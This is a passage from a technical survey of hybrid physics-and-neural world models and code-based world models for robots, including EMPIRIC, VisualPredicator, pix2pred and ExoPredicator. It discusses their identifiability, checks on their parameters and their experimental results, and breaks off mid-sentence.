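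Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on a simulated pendulum with three extra forces that their library could not express exactly. They scored the discovered terms by F1, which is 1 when the equation contains all the true terms and no others. OrthoReg scored 0.93, compared with 0.61 for penalizing the correction's size and 0.43 for using equations with no network. Its equations had 3.6 terms on average, while those from the other two methods had 6.8 and 11.4. F1 measures only which terms appear, so even a perfect score would not show that the coefficients were right.

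OrthoReg gave a clearer equation, but on familiar conditions its error in the pendulum's simulated motion was about 12 times that of the model with a small correction. On one test outside the training range, its error in the rates of change was a few hundred times smaller. On another, all three methods had errors in the simulated motion close to 1, the error from always predicting zero.

OrthoReg helped less on a Duffing oscillator, where F1 rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. It also helped less when the data were very noisy or when the missing forces closely resembled library terms, which is the difficulty in the worked example.

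### Using data from several systems

Some hybrid models have to handle many systems, such as pendulums with different lengths and amounts of friction. A *hybrid generative model* infers physical parameters and neural variables from a recording of a system. The physical parameters go into the equation. The neural variables, which have no preset meaning, go into the network and encode how this system differs from others.

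Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues argue in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2024) that ordinary training cannot identify the neural variables. Some transformations scramble the variables' values without changing their overall distribution, and a flexible network can learn to undo the scrambling. Every recording then has the same probability as before, but the variables mean something different. This argument does not apply to the physical parameters, because their equation is fixed. But in practice the network can still learn to do what the equation is supposed to do, as in the worked example.

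Their remedy uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new system from a few examples. For each recording, the model also receives a few others from the same system and uses them to narrow down the neural variables. The recordings have the same friction, for example, but start from different positions, so a description that works for all of them is more likely to capture the system itself.

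The proof requires at least d × e + 1 different systems, where d is the number of neural variables and e is the number of statistics describing each one. The pendulum in the experiments has three unknowns outside the equation: its damping, and the strength and frequency of an outside force. With two statistics for each, the minimum is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. In the experiment, the correlation between the learned variables and the true unknowns passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight onward.

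The table shows results for this pendulum, whose physical parameter, the natural frequency, ranged from 0.785 to 3.14. Hybrid-VAE is an earlier generative model that limits the network with a penalty. APHYNITY was designed for a single system, so Ye and colleagues added a network to infer each system's parameters.

| | APHYNITY | Hybrid-VAE | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in frequency | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
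| Correlation with the other unknowns | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Error on the recording it was given | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Error from a new starting position | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

Hybrid-VAE and the meta-learning model reproduced the given recording about equally well, but Hybrid-VAE's error from a new starting position was 25 times larger. Testing a model on another recording from the same system can therefore reveal a problem that the usual test misses.

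The improvement in the physical parameter was less consistent. On a simulated double pendulum, the mean squared error in the strength of gravity was 0.458 for APHYNITY, 0.397 for Hybrid-VAE and 0.385 for the meta-learning model. Ye and colleagues also used 21 videos of a real double pendulum, where the true parameters are unknown. The meta-learning model predicted new samples about as well as it reproduced old ones, while the other models' errors grew at least a hundredfold.

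A person may be unable to interpret the neural variables despite the high correlation of 0.99, because that measure allows each true quantity to be a mixture of several learned variables. The pendulum scored only 0.55 on a stricter test that matches variables one to one. One learned variable might therefore combine damping with the strength of the outside force, so a reader could not safely label it "damping". The method also requires knowing which recordings come from the same system. For the videos, Ye and colleagues assumed that each sample came from the same system as the seven just before it.

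### How much the network contributes

A simple way to monitor a hybrid model is to compare the sizes of its two parts. Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics*, call this the contribution ratio:

ρ = size of the network's output / size of the equation's output

Carli and colleagues wanted equations for an existing simulation of the switch to electric lorries, in which hauliers wait for charging stations and charging companies wait for customers. The simulation is difficult to analyse mathematically because it contains if-then-else rules, hard limits and lookup tables. They fitted simple equations to 12 of its variables, froze them and trained a small neural network on what the equations did not capture. They then adjusted the equations and the network together.

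The network's output started close to zero, with a ratio of 0.0036. As training extended from 8-year to 40-year simulations, the ratio rose to about 0.14. Carli and colleagues conclude that the equations capture the main dynamics and that the network makes only local corrections.

A ratio above 1 is a useful warning that the network is contributing more than the equations. It would rule out k = −1 in the worked example, where the ratio is 2.8. But a low ratio doesn't show that the parameters are right. The true value, k = 2, has a ratio of 0.10, while the wrong value, k = 1.82, has a lower ratio of 0.04.

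An average can also hide where the network matters. If the network contributes nothing in 99 situations out of 100 and as much as the equation in the other, the ratio is still only 0.1, assuming the equation's output is similar in size throughout. The lorry model seems to have this problem. Its equations are smooth, so they blur the sudden switches in the simulation, and Carli and colleagues say the model relies mostly on the network at those points. For one variable governed by such a switch, the error was 4% in training and 30% on new scenarios.

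Even a small correction can determine whether the model predicts an important event. Suppose a dam overflows when the water reaches 100 metres. If the equation predicts 99 metres and the network adds 2, the ratio of the correction to the equation's prediction is about 2%, but the model predicts an overflow only because of the network. A reader would learn more from the ratio for each variable, its highest value, and a list of the events that change when the network is switched off.

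### Checks a reader can run

Switching the network off shows what the equation predicts by itself. Those predictions needn't be very accurate, but they should at least go in the right direction. HDTwinGen's drug-decay equation would fail this check, and so would k = −1. The check can't distinguish k = 1.82 from k = 2, because without a network k = 1.82 predicts better over the training range.

Changing a parameter tests either identifiability or editing, depending on whether the network is retrained. The test for identifiability holds the parameter at several values and retrains the network each time. If the error on new data is the same for all of them, the data don't determine the parameter. To test editing, the parameter is changed without retraining the network, and the model is compared with a system that has changed in the same way. If the true coefficient rises by 10%, from 2 to 2.2,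 a reader who raises the model's 1.82 by 10% adds 0.182 instead of 0.2, so the predicted effect of the change is 9% too small.

Refitting on other data is the most revealing check for the worked example. If x is spread evenly between −R and R, the smallest correction gives k = 2 − 0.18R². The estimate is 1.96 when R is 0.5, 1.82 when R is 1, and 1.28 when R is 2. A physical constant should not depend on the data used to fit it, so this drift shows that the equation lacks a term. The estimates approach the true value of 2 as R shrinks.

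A stable estimate can still be wrong, however. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (Kuang and Lin, 2024) proposes that a correction should be unable to imitate the equation, and that adding it should leave the equation's best parameters unchanged. Kuang and Lin fitted a simplified equation to a simulated pendulum pushed at a fixed frequency, and designed a correction that could respond only at other frequencies. When they subtracted the correction from the data and estimated the damping again, the estimate changed by only 0.0003, or 0.047%. Those figures imply an estimate of about 0.64, although the true value was 0.5. The simplified equation was already giving the wrong estimate before the correction was added.

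Kuang and Lin's design stops a network from hiding a bad equation. When they pushed the pendulum much harder, the equation's predictions were off by nearly 90%, and so were those of the full model. They count this as a success because a user can see that the equation no longer applies.

### Applying these results to other programs

All of this research concerns numerical equations, so extending it to code world models in general is an inference. The same problem probably arises wherever a neural component can undo the effect of a line of code. If a program gives the stiff door a probability of opening and a network then adjusts it, the log determines only the final probability of 80%, and the program's own value could be 50% or 95%. Similarly, a wrong rule could fit the data if a vision model mislabels the concept that the rule uses.

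The remedies are harder to transfer. Finding the smallest correction requires a measure of distance between programs, and it isn't clear how far a program that opens a door at random is from one that counts pushes. Sharpness-aware training needs gradients, so it has the same limit as HDTwinGen. The reader's checks need neither a distance measure nor gradients, but a program may crash without its neural component. Someone then has to choose a substitute, such as a fixed answer, and the result of the check will depend on that choice.

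## Writing missing physics as code instead of a neural correction: EMPIRIC

A neural network that corrects an equation can also hide errors in it. An alternative is to write the missing part of the model as code, so that every term has a name. EMPIRIC, a robot agent from September 2026, does this for a physics engine, a program that computes how solid objects move, collide and fall. A standard engine can predict where a toppled domino lands, but it has no rules for glue, airflow or boiling water.

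### Earlier corrections with neural networks

Robotics researchers first filled such gaps with networks. In *Combining Physical Simulators and Object-Based Networks for Control*, Ajay, Bauza and colleagues (2019) had a robot use one steel disk to push another to a target. A physics engine made a first prediction, and a network corrected it. With the network trained only on simulated pushes, the robot succeeded on 17 of 25 hard pushes. After the network was trained further on 1,200 real pushes, the robot succeeded on 24. The average error in the second disk's predicted position was 6.4 mm for the engine alone and 1.5 mm for the final system.

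*NeuralSim* (Heiden, Millard and colleagues, 2020) puts networks inside the engine, where they can adjust a single quantity such as a friction force. A penalty on the network's input weights made each correction depend on only a few quantities. When the engine lacked the joint friction of a simulated double pendulum, the trained network relied on joint velocity, which the friction depended on. A reader could see from this which quantity mattered, but not the formula for the friction.

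Some simulators still use neural networks to correct for missing physics. *PhysCoRe* (2026), which simulates soft objects, starts the correction at zero and limits its size. Such limits keep a correction small but don't ensure that it makes physical sense. *Augmenting Differentiable Simulators with Neural Networks to Close the Sim2Real Gap* (2020) notes that penalising a network's contribution doesn't stop it from violating conservation of energy or momentum.

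### Two glued blocks that look the same

In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent, Claude Opus 5, a physics engine with a model of the scene and had it write a program that extends the engine. They call the result a residual world model, although the added code can create forces, joints or new variables and doesn't have to work by adding a number to the engine's prediction.

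In one task, the robot glues blocks into a bridge. The engine has no glue, so it predicts that lifting one block will leave its partner behind. In the task, a glued pair sometimes comes apart when the robot lifts one block and sometimes stays joined, with nothing visible beforehand to tell the two cases apart. No rule based on the current scene can explain the difference. The agent can instead add a variable for how long the blocks have touched and a threshold for how long the glue takes to cure. In simplified form:

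```python
def update_memory(memory, touching):
    if touching:
        memory["contact_time"] += 1

def apply_glue(engine, memory, cure_time):
    if memory["contact_time"] >= cure_time:
        engine.join("block_1", "block_2")
```

At each step the engine moves the objects, `update_memory` counts the contact, and `apply_glue` joins the blocks if the glue has cured. The engine then computes how the joined blocks swing, tilt and collide, so the agent doesn't have to write rules for that.

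The contact time plays the same role as the hidden counter in the door that opens on every third push. It is a named variable that any part of the program can use and a person can inspect, unlike a count inside one of PoE-World's experts.

The update uses only facts the robot can observe, such as whether the blocks touch. The same code can therefore run on simulated steps and on the robot's real history, which is how the agent estimates the contact time during a task.

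### Inferring the cure time and the bond together

The robot can't see whether glue has cured, and its position readings in this task have a typical error of 5 mm. EMPIRIC therefore keeps a belief over the parameters θ (such as the cure time), the visible state x (such as the blocks' positions) and the program's hidden variables z:

belief(θ, x, z) ≈ q(θ) × q(x | recent observations) × [z = G_θ(history)]

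The two q terms are probability distributions. G_θ runs the program's update on the real history with parameters θ, and the bracket is 1 if z matches the result and 0 otherwise. Given that history, each possible cure time therefore determines whether a joint has bonded.

To estimate θ, the software replays the recorded actions with different parameter values and favours those whose predictions match the observations. If even the best values leave errors larger than the expected noise, it widens the range of plausible values, roughly doubling it when the squared errors are four times too large. If none of the values it tries come close to matching a recording, it leaves that recording out of the fit and reports it to the agent as a sign of a missing mechanism.

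Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair of blocks came apart after 40 steps of contact and another held after 90. The cure time is then between 40 and 90 steps. If every value in that range is equally likely, a new pair that has touched for 60 steps has a 40% chance of having bonded, because that is the probability that the cure time is at most 60.

As a shortcut, EMPIRIC treats the parameters as independent in the simulated tasks, which understates the uncertainty when they are linked. For example, a light domino in a weak wind can move just like a heavy one in a strong wind. EMPIRIC also doesn't use later evidence to correct the hidden variables, so if sensor noise makes the program miss some contact, its contact count stays too low. The particle filters in POMDP Coder and Pinductor could help correct such an error, but EMPIRIC updates its belief about the parameters only when the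 agent runs a new fit.

### Choosing plans and experiments

The agent proposes plans, which are sequences of skills such as picking up a block, placing it and waiting. The software draws 16 combinations of parameters and states from the belief and simulates the plan from each one. The share of simulations that succeed is the plan's estimated chance of success. In the example, lifting the new pair immediately would succeed in about 40% of draws, and waiting another 30 steps would succeed in all of them. With only 16 draws, the standard error of an estimate can be as large as 12.5 percentage points.

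The software uses the same draws to rate experiments. For a yes-or-no observation, such as whether both blocks rise together, the expected information about the parameters is

H(average of r_i) − average of H(r_i)

Here r_i is the probability of a "yes" under draw i. H measures uncertainty about the answer to a yes-or-no question in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for even odds. The subtracted term removes the uncertainty from sensor noise, which would remain even if the parameters were known.

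If noise can't affect the answer, lifting the pair after 60 steps gives 0.97 bits of information. Lifting after 65 steps gives a full bit, because half of the possible cure times are shorter. Lifting after 90 steps gives none, because the joint holds in every draw. The most informative lift is a poor choice for building a bridge, since the joint has an even chance of failing. The agent decides whether an experiment is worth the steps it uses.

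### Results on five simulated tasks

Besides the bridge, the tasks were setting up a chain of dominoes, releasing balloons so that a box floats at a given height, boiling jugs of water, and steering a ball with fans. Each agent attempted every task five times, and a run counted as a success only if the agent completed both the training version and a changed test version. All agents used Claude Opus 5.

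| Agent | Runs solved, of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent given the true dynamics | 25 |
| Agent with no supplied simulator | 16 |
| Agent given the scene files and engine code | 14 |
| Agent that writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| EMPIRIC without the fitting tool | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |

EMPIRIC's lead over the three rival agents is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Many of the rivals' failures came from assuming that a new situation would work like the ones they had seen. In the domino task, for instance, some agents assumed that a chain that turns a corner would fall like a straight one, but an angled hit can spin a domino instead of toppling it. The physics engine already handles such hits. EMPIRIC added no new mechanism for dominoes and only adjusted the friction, from 0.10 to 0.50 in one recorded run.

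The experiment shows that a capable coding agent does better with an engine it can extend than with a simulator it has to write alone. It doesn't show that code works better than a neural correction for this purpose, because none of the rivals used one.

The evidence for fitting and for explicit uncertainty is weaker. If removing a feature made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 against 20 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 25 against 21 about 11%. The agent without the fitting tool also sometimes wrote its own. In the boiling task, it solved every run and took fewer steps on average than the full system (988 against 1,331).

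Five of the nine failures in these two reduced versions happened in the balloon task, and in all five, balloons burst on the ceiling. The robot can't recapture a released balloon, and the box can rise well above its final height before it settles. In one run, the version without explicit uncertainty relied on a simulation that predicted 15 mm of clearance, although earlier simulations had been wrong by more than that. The full system used its past errors to reject a release with a small margin. With fans or water, the agent can often correct a bad estimate partway through, so knowing the size of the uncertainty matters less.

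No comparison isolates the effect of how the experiments are chosen. Bai and Xiong tried a related idea in *VisualPatchWorld*, running five short experiments on which the predictions of several candidate programs differed most. Across 24 combinations of task, fitting method and language model, this improved planning in six and made it worse in six. Five experiments may be too few, and they were meant to choose between programs, not to estimate parameters.

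EMPIRIC uses more computation to reduce the number of steps it takes in the environment. A median run used 424 simulations and 162 language-model turns and took 107 minutes. The agent with no supplied simulator used 115 turns and took 64 minutes.

### Wind and dominoes on a real robot

Liang and colleagues also tested EMPIRIC once on a real robot arm with a fan and two dominoes. The agent knew neither the dominoes' masses nor the strength of the wind. It placed each domino about 25 cm from the fan and ran the fan for two seconds. The green domino stayed upright, and the gray one toppled and slid. The agent then wrote a wind model, which looks roughly like this:

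```python
def wind_force(t, hold_time, force, decay_time):
    if t < hold_time:              # fan button held down
        return force
    return force * exp(-(t - hold_time) / decay_time)
```

For the test, the robot had to land the green domino in a patch farther from the fan. The model predicted that the wind alone could not do this from any starting position, so the agent stood the gray domino upwind of the green one, where its fall would help knock the green one over. The model predicted that the green domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm. It slid 9.9 cm and landed in the patch.

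The model predicted the slide well even though some of its parameters were barely known. The agent initially assumed that the wind's decay time was between 0.1 and 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.70 seconds. Both experiments together narrowed this estimate only slightly, to 3.28 ± 1.46 seconds. The mass of a domino is also uncertain if it doesn't move, because that gives only a lower limit. The upper limit for the green domino, 0.40 kg, came from the starting assumptions, and the predicted slide depends on that limit.

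Anyone who reads the function can see that it treats the wind as equally strong at every distance from the fan. Both experiments took place at about the same distance, so they could not have shown whether the wind weakens farther away. In the test, the gray domino stood 20 cm from the fan and the green one 37.5 cm away, but the model applied the same force to both. The prediction was still accurate, but someone who wanted to use the program across a whole room would know which line to fix first.

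### Uncertainty without chance

EMPIRIC's learned simulator is deterministic. Its belief covers fixed quantities that the agent doesn't know, not outcomes that vary by chance. The simulated tasks were also deterministic, apart from their starting conditions and sensor noise.

Suppose instead that the cure time varied from joint to joint. One pair might hold after 60 steps and another separate after 70, so no single threshold would fit both. The agent might invent a cause for the difference, as a language model might for the door that sticks. Liang and colleagues suggest treating chance as further hidden parameters, but leave this to future work. For glue, that could mean a separate cure time for each joint. They also haven't tested whether the belief's probabilities are accurate on new data.

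The agent also starts with the scene's geometry and a list of named features, such as each block's position and which faces carry glue, so it doesn't have to interpret raw images. It can invent hidden variables, but it doesn't learn to extract new features from images.

### A readable program with the wrong law

Writing physics as code doesn't make the physics right. Bai and Xiong tested six earlier methods on a simulated arm with two links, where the goal is to move the fingertip to a target. The correct law for the fingertip's position is

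x = L₁ cos a + L₂ cos(a + b)

y = L₁ sin a + L₂ sin(a + b)

Here a and b are the shoulder and elbow angles, and L₁ and L₂ are the link lengths. Each method produced one program with each of three language models. Of the 18 programs, 17 loaded, and none of them contained a sine or cosine. Six moved the fingertip directly along the x and y axes in response to the action, and did worse than a program that always predicts no change.

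A wrong law can still look accurate over one step. Each link is 0.12 m long, so turning the shoulder of a straight arm by 0.05 radians moves the fingertip by only 1.2 cm. The fingertip moves up if the arm points right and left if the arm points up, so a rule with one fixed direction can't match both. In one of Bai and Xiong's examples, the best such rule gave the action almost no effect, and the predicted fingertip stayed almost still. After 40 such turns in the same direction, the real fingertip would be 40 cm from where it started, but a planner couldn't use the rule to choose between actions because the predictions would be nearly the same for all of them.

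*VisualPatchWorld* chooses the form of a law separately from its constants. A language model proposes six programs that differ in structure, each with named constants. Ordinary least squares fits the constants, and the software selects the program with the lowest error over several steps on held-out recordings. With Qwen3.5, every run selected the correct law, and the fitted link lengths were within 3% of the true ones. The selected programs reached the target in 88.5% of attempts on average, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier method using that language model.

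Fitting can't help if no proposal contains the right law. Qwen3-Coder never proposed that law and succeeded in 16.4% of attempts, the same rate as predicting no change. Bai and Xiong then had each language model write a short library of general mechanics before seeing any task. With its library in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder proposed the law and succeeded in 84.4% of attempts.

### Trouble with contact

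The hardest task was pushing a T-shaped block into position, because the effect of a push depends on where it touches the block. With Qwen3.5, programs from a single round of proposals succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on average. Bai and Xiong then had the language model write separate code for contact and checked that code with physics tests, such as whether an off-centre push turns the block in the right direction.

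| Program for pushing the block | Success |
|---|---|
| Contact code that passes 7 of 9 tests | 53.1% |
| Contact code that passes all 9 | 83.1% |
| The same, with the pusher's motion identified from the recordings | 92.3% |
| Hand-written program | 96.4% |

The last two tests check for bugs that Bai and Xiong found while investigating why planning with the earlier code worked badly. One bug made the block rotate about the wrong point. Only Qwen3.5 wrote contact code that passed all nine tests. New kinds of contact may need new tests. EMPIRIC avoids much of the work of writing and testing contact code because its engine already handles contact between solid objects.

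Tested code can also make results worse when the recordings contain few of the events it describes. Adding code for walls, joints and grasping lowered average success across four tasks from 91.8% to 88.0%. In a task with two rooms, only 21 of 892 recorded steps included contact with a wall, too few to fit the wall's position correctly.

Fitted constants can hide a mistake even without a neural network, as they did in an earlier version of the pushing program. That version used the wrong law for the pusher's motion, and fitting distorted the contact constants to compensate. In various runs, friction drifted from 0.9 to −0.13, and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003. These programs still succeeded in 80% of attempts on average. When Bai and Xiong corrected only the pusher's motion, success fell to 52%, because the constants were still compensating for the old error.

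A reader could at least see that something was wrong, since negative friction would speed up a sliding block. Similarly, anyone who knows how an arm bends would notice that the fingertip programs use no angles in their formula for position.

Omissions are harder to notice. Two programs for the arm had the same correct law and nearly the same constants, but only one stopped the elbow at about 159 degrees, close to its real limit of 160. Without that line of code, its success rate fell to 82.8%, although the error on held-out recordings barely changed because the arm seldom reached the limit. Bai and Xiong exposed the omission with a test that takes little computation, running each program for ten steps with the most extreme actions. The programs that bent the elbow past its limit were the ones that planned worse.

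## Asking a vision-language model what is true: VisualPredicator and its successors

EMPIRIC starts with a list of named features, so something else has to extract them from camera images. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot agent that chooses which facts to extract. For each fact, the agent has a short Python function, called a predicate, which can query a vision-language model about the image. A vision-language model is a network that takes images and text and outputs text. The rules that predict an action's effects use only the predicates' true-or-false values, so the world model stays symbolic even though its perception is neural.

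### From an image to a rule

In one of the test tasks, a simulated robot fills cups with coffee. It has built-in skills such as picking up a jug, but has to learn when they work and what they change. One learned predicate, slightly simplified, checks whether the jug is in the coffee machine:

```python
def jug_in_machine(state, jug, machine):
    robot = state.get_objects("robot")[0]
    if holding(state, robot, jug):
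        return False
    image = state.crop_to_objects([jug, machine])
    return state.evaluate_simple_assertion(
        f"{jug.id_name} is placed inside {machine.id_name}.", image)
```

The function first checks whether the robot is holding the jug, because a held jug can't be in the machine. If the robot isn't holding it, the function crops the image to the jug and the machine, and the vision-language model evaluates whether the sentence is true. The software draws a number on each object so that the sentence can refer to it. The prompt also includes the previous image, the last action and the previous answer, which help when the robot's arm blocks the view.

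Some predicates need no image. One reads the jug's angle from the robot's object data. Others, called derived predicates, use only the values of other predicates, for example to check whether both sides of a balance hold the same number of blocks.

The agent learned this rule for switching on the machine:

```
turn on machine
    requires:  JugInMachine(jug, machine)
    adds:      JugFilled(jug)
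    removes:   nothing
```

If s is the set of facts that are currently true, and s contains everything the rule requires, the next state is

s′ = (s ∪ added facts) \ removed facts

The planner searches over these sets of facts. It needs the vision-language model to read the starting state, but not to predict what each action will do.

### How the agent finds its predicates

The agent starts with little more than the predicates that define its goals. It makes plans, tries them, and records which skills worked. A vision-language model then proposes new predicates in response to three kinds of prompt. With the first, the model looks for what distinguishes states where a skill worked from states where it failed. With the second, it looks for what changed between the states before and after a successful action. With the third, it proposes logical extensions of existing predicates, which supply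 most of the agent's derived predicates. Liang and colleagues found that models often struggled with the first prompt and did better with the second, because the successful action indicated what to look for.

Many proposals are useless, so the software learns rules from each candidate set of predicates and scores the set:

score = (successes the rules allow + failures they rule out) / all attempts − a small penalty for each predicate

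The search starts from the goal predicates and adds one candidate at a time. Once the agent has enough successful plans, it switches to a score that also measures how efficiently the planner works. In one run on the coffee task, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds, and the agent kept 9 of 46 candidate predicates.

The score also reflects how accurately the vision-language model answers each question. Suppose a skill works exactly when the jug is in the machine. If the model is right 95% of the time with one wording of the question and 70% with another, the first would explain 95% of the attempts and the second 70%, so the search would rank the first higher.

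The agent also prefers rules with few conditions. An older method treats every fact that was true each time a skill worked as a condition for using that skill. If the robot has only filled one cup, that method may require the jug to be in the machine before pouring, so with three cups the robot would keep putting the jug back. VisualPredicator drops conditions that it doesn't need to explain the failures.

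This can also leave out real requirements. The learned rule for taking the jug out of the machine doesn't require an open gripper. The omission is harmless with only one jug, because the robot can't be holding the jug while it is in the machine. If a second jug were added, the rule would need the condition.

### Results, and the questions the model couldn't answer

Liang and colleagues used five kinds of simulated task: covering marked areas with blocks, doing the same with some blocks too heavy to lift, building towers, making coffee, and balancing blocks to switch on a machine. The test tasks had more objects than the training tasks, and each result is an average over five runs of 50 test tasks each. They plot the success rates without listing the numbers, and describe them as nearly perfect and similar to those of hand-written predicates and rules.

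MAPLE, a reinforcement learning method, did poorly with a similar amount of experience, even on its training tasks. ViLa, in which a vision-language model plans the actions directly, handled covering areas but often tried to pick up a block when the robot already held one. A version of VisualPredicator without image questions or derived predicates also did well at covering areas, but it couldn't reliably determine from coordinates whether the jug was in the machine.

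These success rates depend on some human help with perception. In the heavy-block task, the researchers first made the blocks look like wood and metal, but the vision-language model couldn't tell them apart consistently. White and black blocks didn't work either, so they switched to green and red. The model also couldn't judge whether the jug was full, so they supplied that predicate themselves. PoE-World also needed hand corrections to OCAtari's object detection. Newer vision-language models would probably need less of this help.

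### Learning from a few demonstrations: pix2pred

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a real robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot. The system, pix2pred, learns from 6 to 10 demonstrations filmed from a person's point of view, then plans for the robot. In the Cleanup task, the robot puts objects in a bin and wipes a table. In the Juice task, it operates a juicer.

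The vision-language model proposes many predicates, including synonyms and opposites. Each visual predicate is only a name, such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)`, which the software sends to the model as a question. A search then selects a small set that helps the planner. Without this selection, pix2pred failed completely in simulation, because its rules overfitted to more than a hundred predicates.

Wrong answers also interfere with learning the rules. Suppose a skill requires a certain fact to be true, and the model detects that fact 95% of the time. Over ten demonstrations, the chance that the fact is detected every time is only about 60%, but the chance that it is detected at least eight times is about 99%. In most simulated tasks, pix2pred therefore accepts any condition that appears true in at least 80% of the examples. For the real robot, Athalye and colleagues required conditions to hold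 in every example, but discarded any rule that covered less than 40% of a skill's uses.

The table shows how often each system produced a correct plan on the real-world tasks. ViLa received the same demonstrations.

| Test | pix2pred | ViLa |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, new objects, rooms or numbers of objects | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Cleanup, new goals | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Juice, new objects, rooms or numbers of objects | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
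| Juice, new goals | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The samples are small, but the difference is clearest on new goals, where the system has to combine steps from separate demonstrations. In one test, the robot had to tip an eraser out of a bin, wipe the table with it and put it back. In simulation, pix2pred beat earlier approaches on four of five test sets and was about level with ViLa on a kitchen task that took only two actions.

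Athalye and colleagues inspected the failures by hand. Every failure on the real-world tasks, and most in simulation, happened because the vision-language model misjudged a predicate, not because the learned rules were wrong. The researchers had already marked the two regions on the table in the Juice task, because the model couldn't tell whether a cup was under the right valve, however they worded the question.

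### How errors add up across answers

Suppose a rule has five conditions, and the vision-language model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It then judges all five correctly about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

Random errors rule out possible actions more often than they allow impossible ones, at least for rules whose conditions all have to be true. If all five conditions are true, there is a 23% chance that at least one answer is wrong and the planner treats the action as unavailable. If exactly one condition is false, the planner wrongly treats the action as available only when the model misjudges that condition and gets the other four right, which happens 0.05 × 0.95^4, or about 4%, of the time.

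The more conditions a rule has, the more accurately the vision-language model must judge each one. The learned rule for running the juicer has ten conditions, so the model would have to judge each one correctly 99.5% of the time to get all ten right 95% of the time. In practice, the robot doesn't check all ten at the start, because earlier steps in the plan make some of them true.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. For speed, pix2pred puts all its questions about a scene in one prompt, although Athalye and colleagues expect separate prompts to be more accurate. Later prompts include the previous answers, so a mistake can carry over between steps. During training, pix2pred uses a further prompt to have the model check for carried-over mistakes.

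If errors tend to occur together, the model gets all five conditions right more than 77% of the time, but asking it again helps less. If errors were independent, taking the majority of three answers would raise accuracy from 95% to 99.3% on each condition, and from 77% to 96% on all five together. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees the image, asking again doesn't help, and the robot needs a view from another angle.

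Neither system records how uncertain an answer is, and pix2pred treats "unknown" as false. Liang and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each fact, such as a 0.9 probability that the jug is full. A program could then treat the vision-language model as a detector with known error rates and update a belief, as POMDP Coder does in its search for the apple.

### Processes with random delays: ExoPredicator

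In VisualPredicator and pix2pred, facts change only when the robot acts. But a jug under a running tap goes on filling while the robot does something else. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, added rules for such processes. One learned process looks like this, with the numbers rounded:

```
jug fills
    starts when:  FaucetOn(faucet), JugAtFaucet(jug, faucet)
    requires throughout:  the same two facts
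    adds:         JugIsFull(jug)
    delay:        33 steps, give or take 7
    strength:     1.28
```

When the starting conditions become true, the software draws a delay at random. If the conditions still hold when the delay ends, the effect can occur. The planner can also choose to wait, which skips ahead to the next time any fact changes.

The strength determines how likely the effect is once the delay has ended. If only one process is acting on the fact, the probability is

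1 / (1 + e^(W_F − W))

Here W is the strength of the process, and W_F is the strength of a general tendency for facts to stay as they are. For an 80% chance, W has to exceed W_F by 1.39. Like PoE-World's weights, a strength of 1.28 means little by itself.

To learn a process, the software groups the recorded changes by effect, and a language model proposes conditions for each group. The software scores each proposal by how well it explains the timing of the changes, with a penalty for extra conditions. The software has no record of which earlier event led to which effect, so it fits a probability distribution over the possible arrival times.

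The table shows success rates on new tasks. The version without learning had only the robot's own actions and a few starting predicates.

| Task | ExoPredicator | Hand-written model | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling cups with coffee | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Watering plants | 93.3% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Boiling water | 92.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Toppling dominoes | 98.7% | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Steering a ball with fans | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0% |

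The 62% for dominoes is misleading because some of those tasks are impossible. An agent gets credit on these for finding no plan, and an agent that knows nothing about falling dominoes will often find none.

ExoPredicator describes predicates as functions that query a vision-language model, but in its experiments the functions read the simulator's object features instead. Its success rates therefore don't show how well the method would work when the vision-language model gives wrong answers.

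Some failures in the water-boiling task happen for a different reason. Water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it, or if the jug under it is full. The agent learned only the first case. Liang and colleagues assume that at most one process causes each effect, so their method can't learn both causes of a spill unless it invents a predicate that covers them.

The learned spilling process has a delay of 1.0005 steps and a strength of −0.0029. The software initializes delays close to 1 and strengths close to 0, so fitting seems to have barely changed them. The delay is probably a default rather than evidence that water spills after one step.

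### Correct predictions from the wrong concepts

A predicate's name can be more seriously misleading than a default number. A system may predict well even though its concepts don't match their names, a problem researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. A network takes in an image of the road and predicts whether each of two concepts, `pedestrian` and `red_light`, is true. A fixed rule stops the car if either is true. The training data contain images and the correct action, stop or go, but no labels for the concepts. The network can then learn to predict `red_light` whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never to predict `pedestrian`.

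The next table adds a second rule that the car follows in an emergency: it may go unless there is a pedestrian.

| On the road | Network reports | Normal rule | Emergency rule | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

The network makes no mistakes under the normal rule but is dangerous under the emergency rule. Its explanations are also wrong, since it reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian.

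More generally, let c be the true concepts, α(c) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule. Every prediction is correct if

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data

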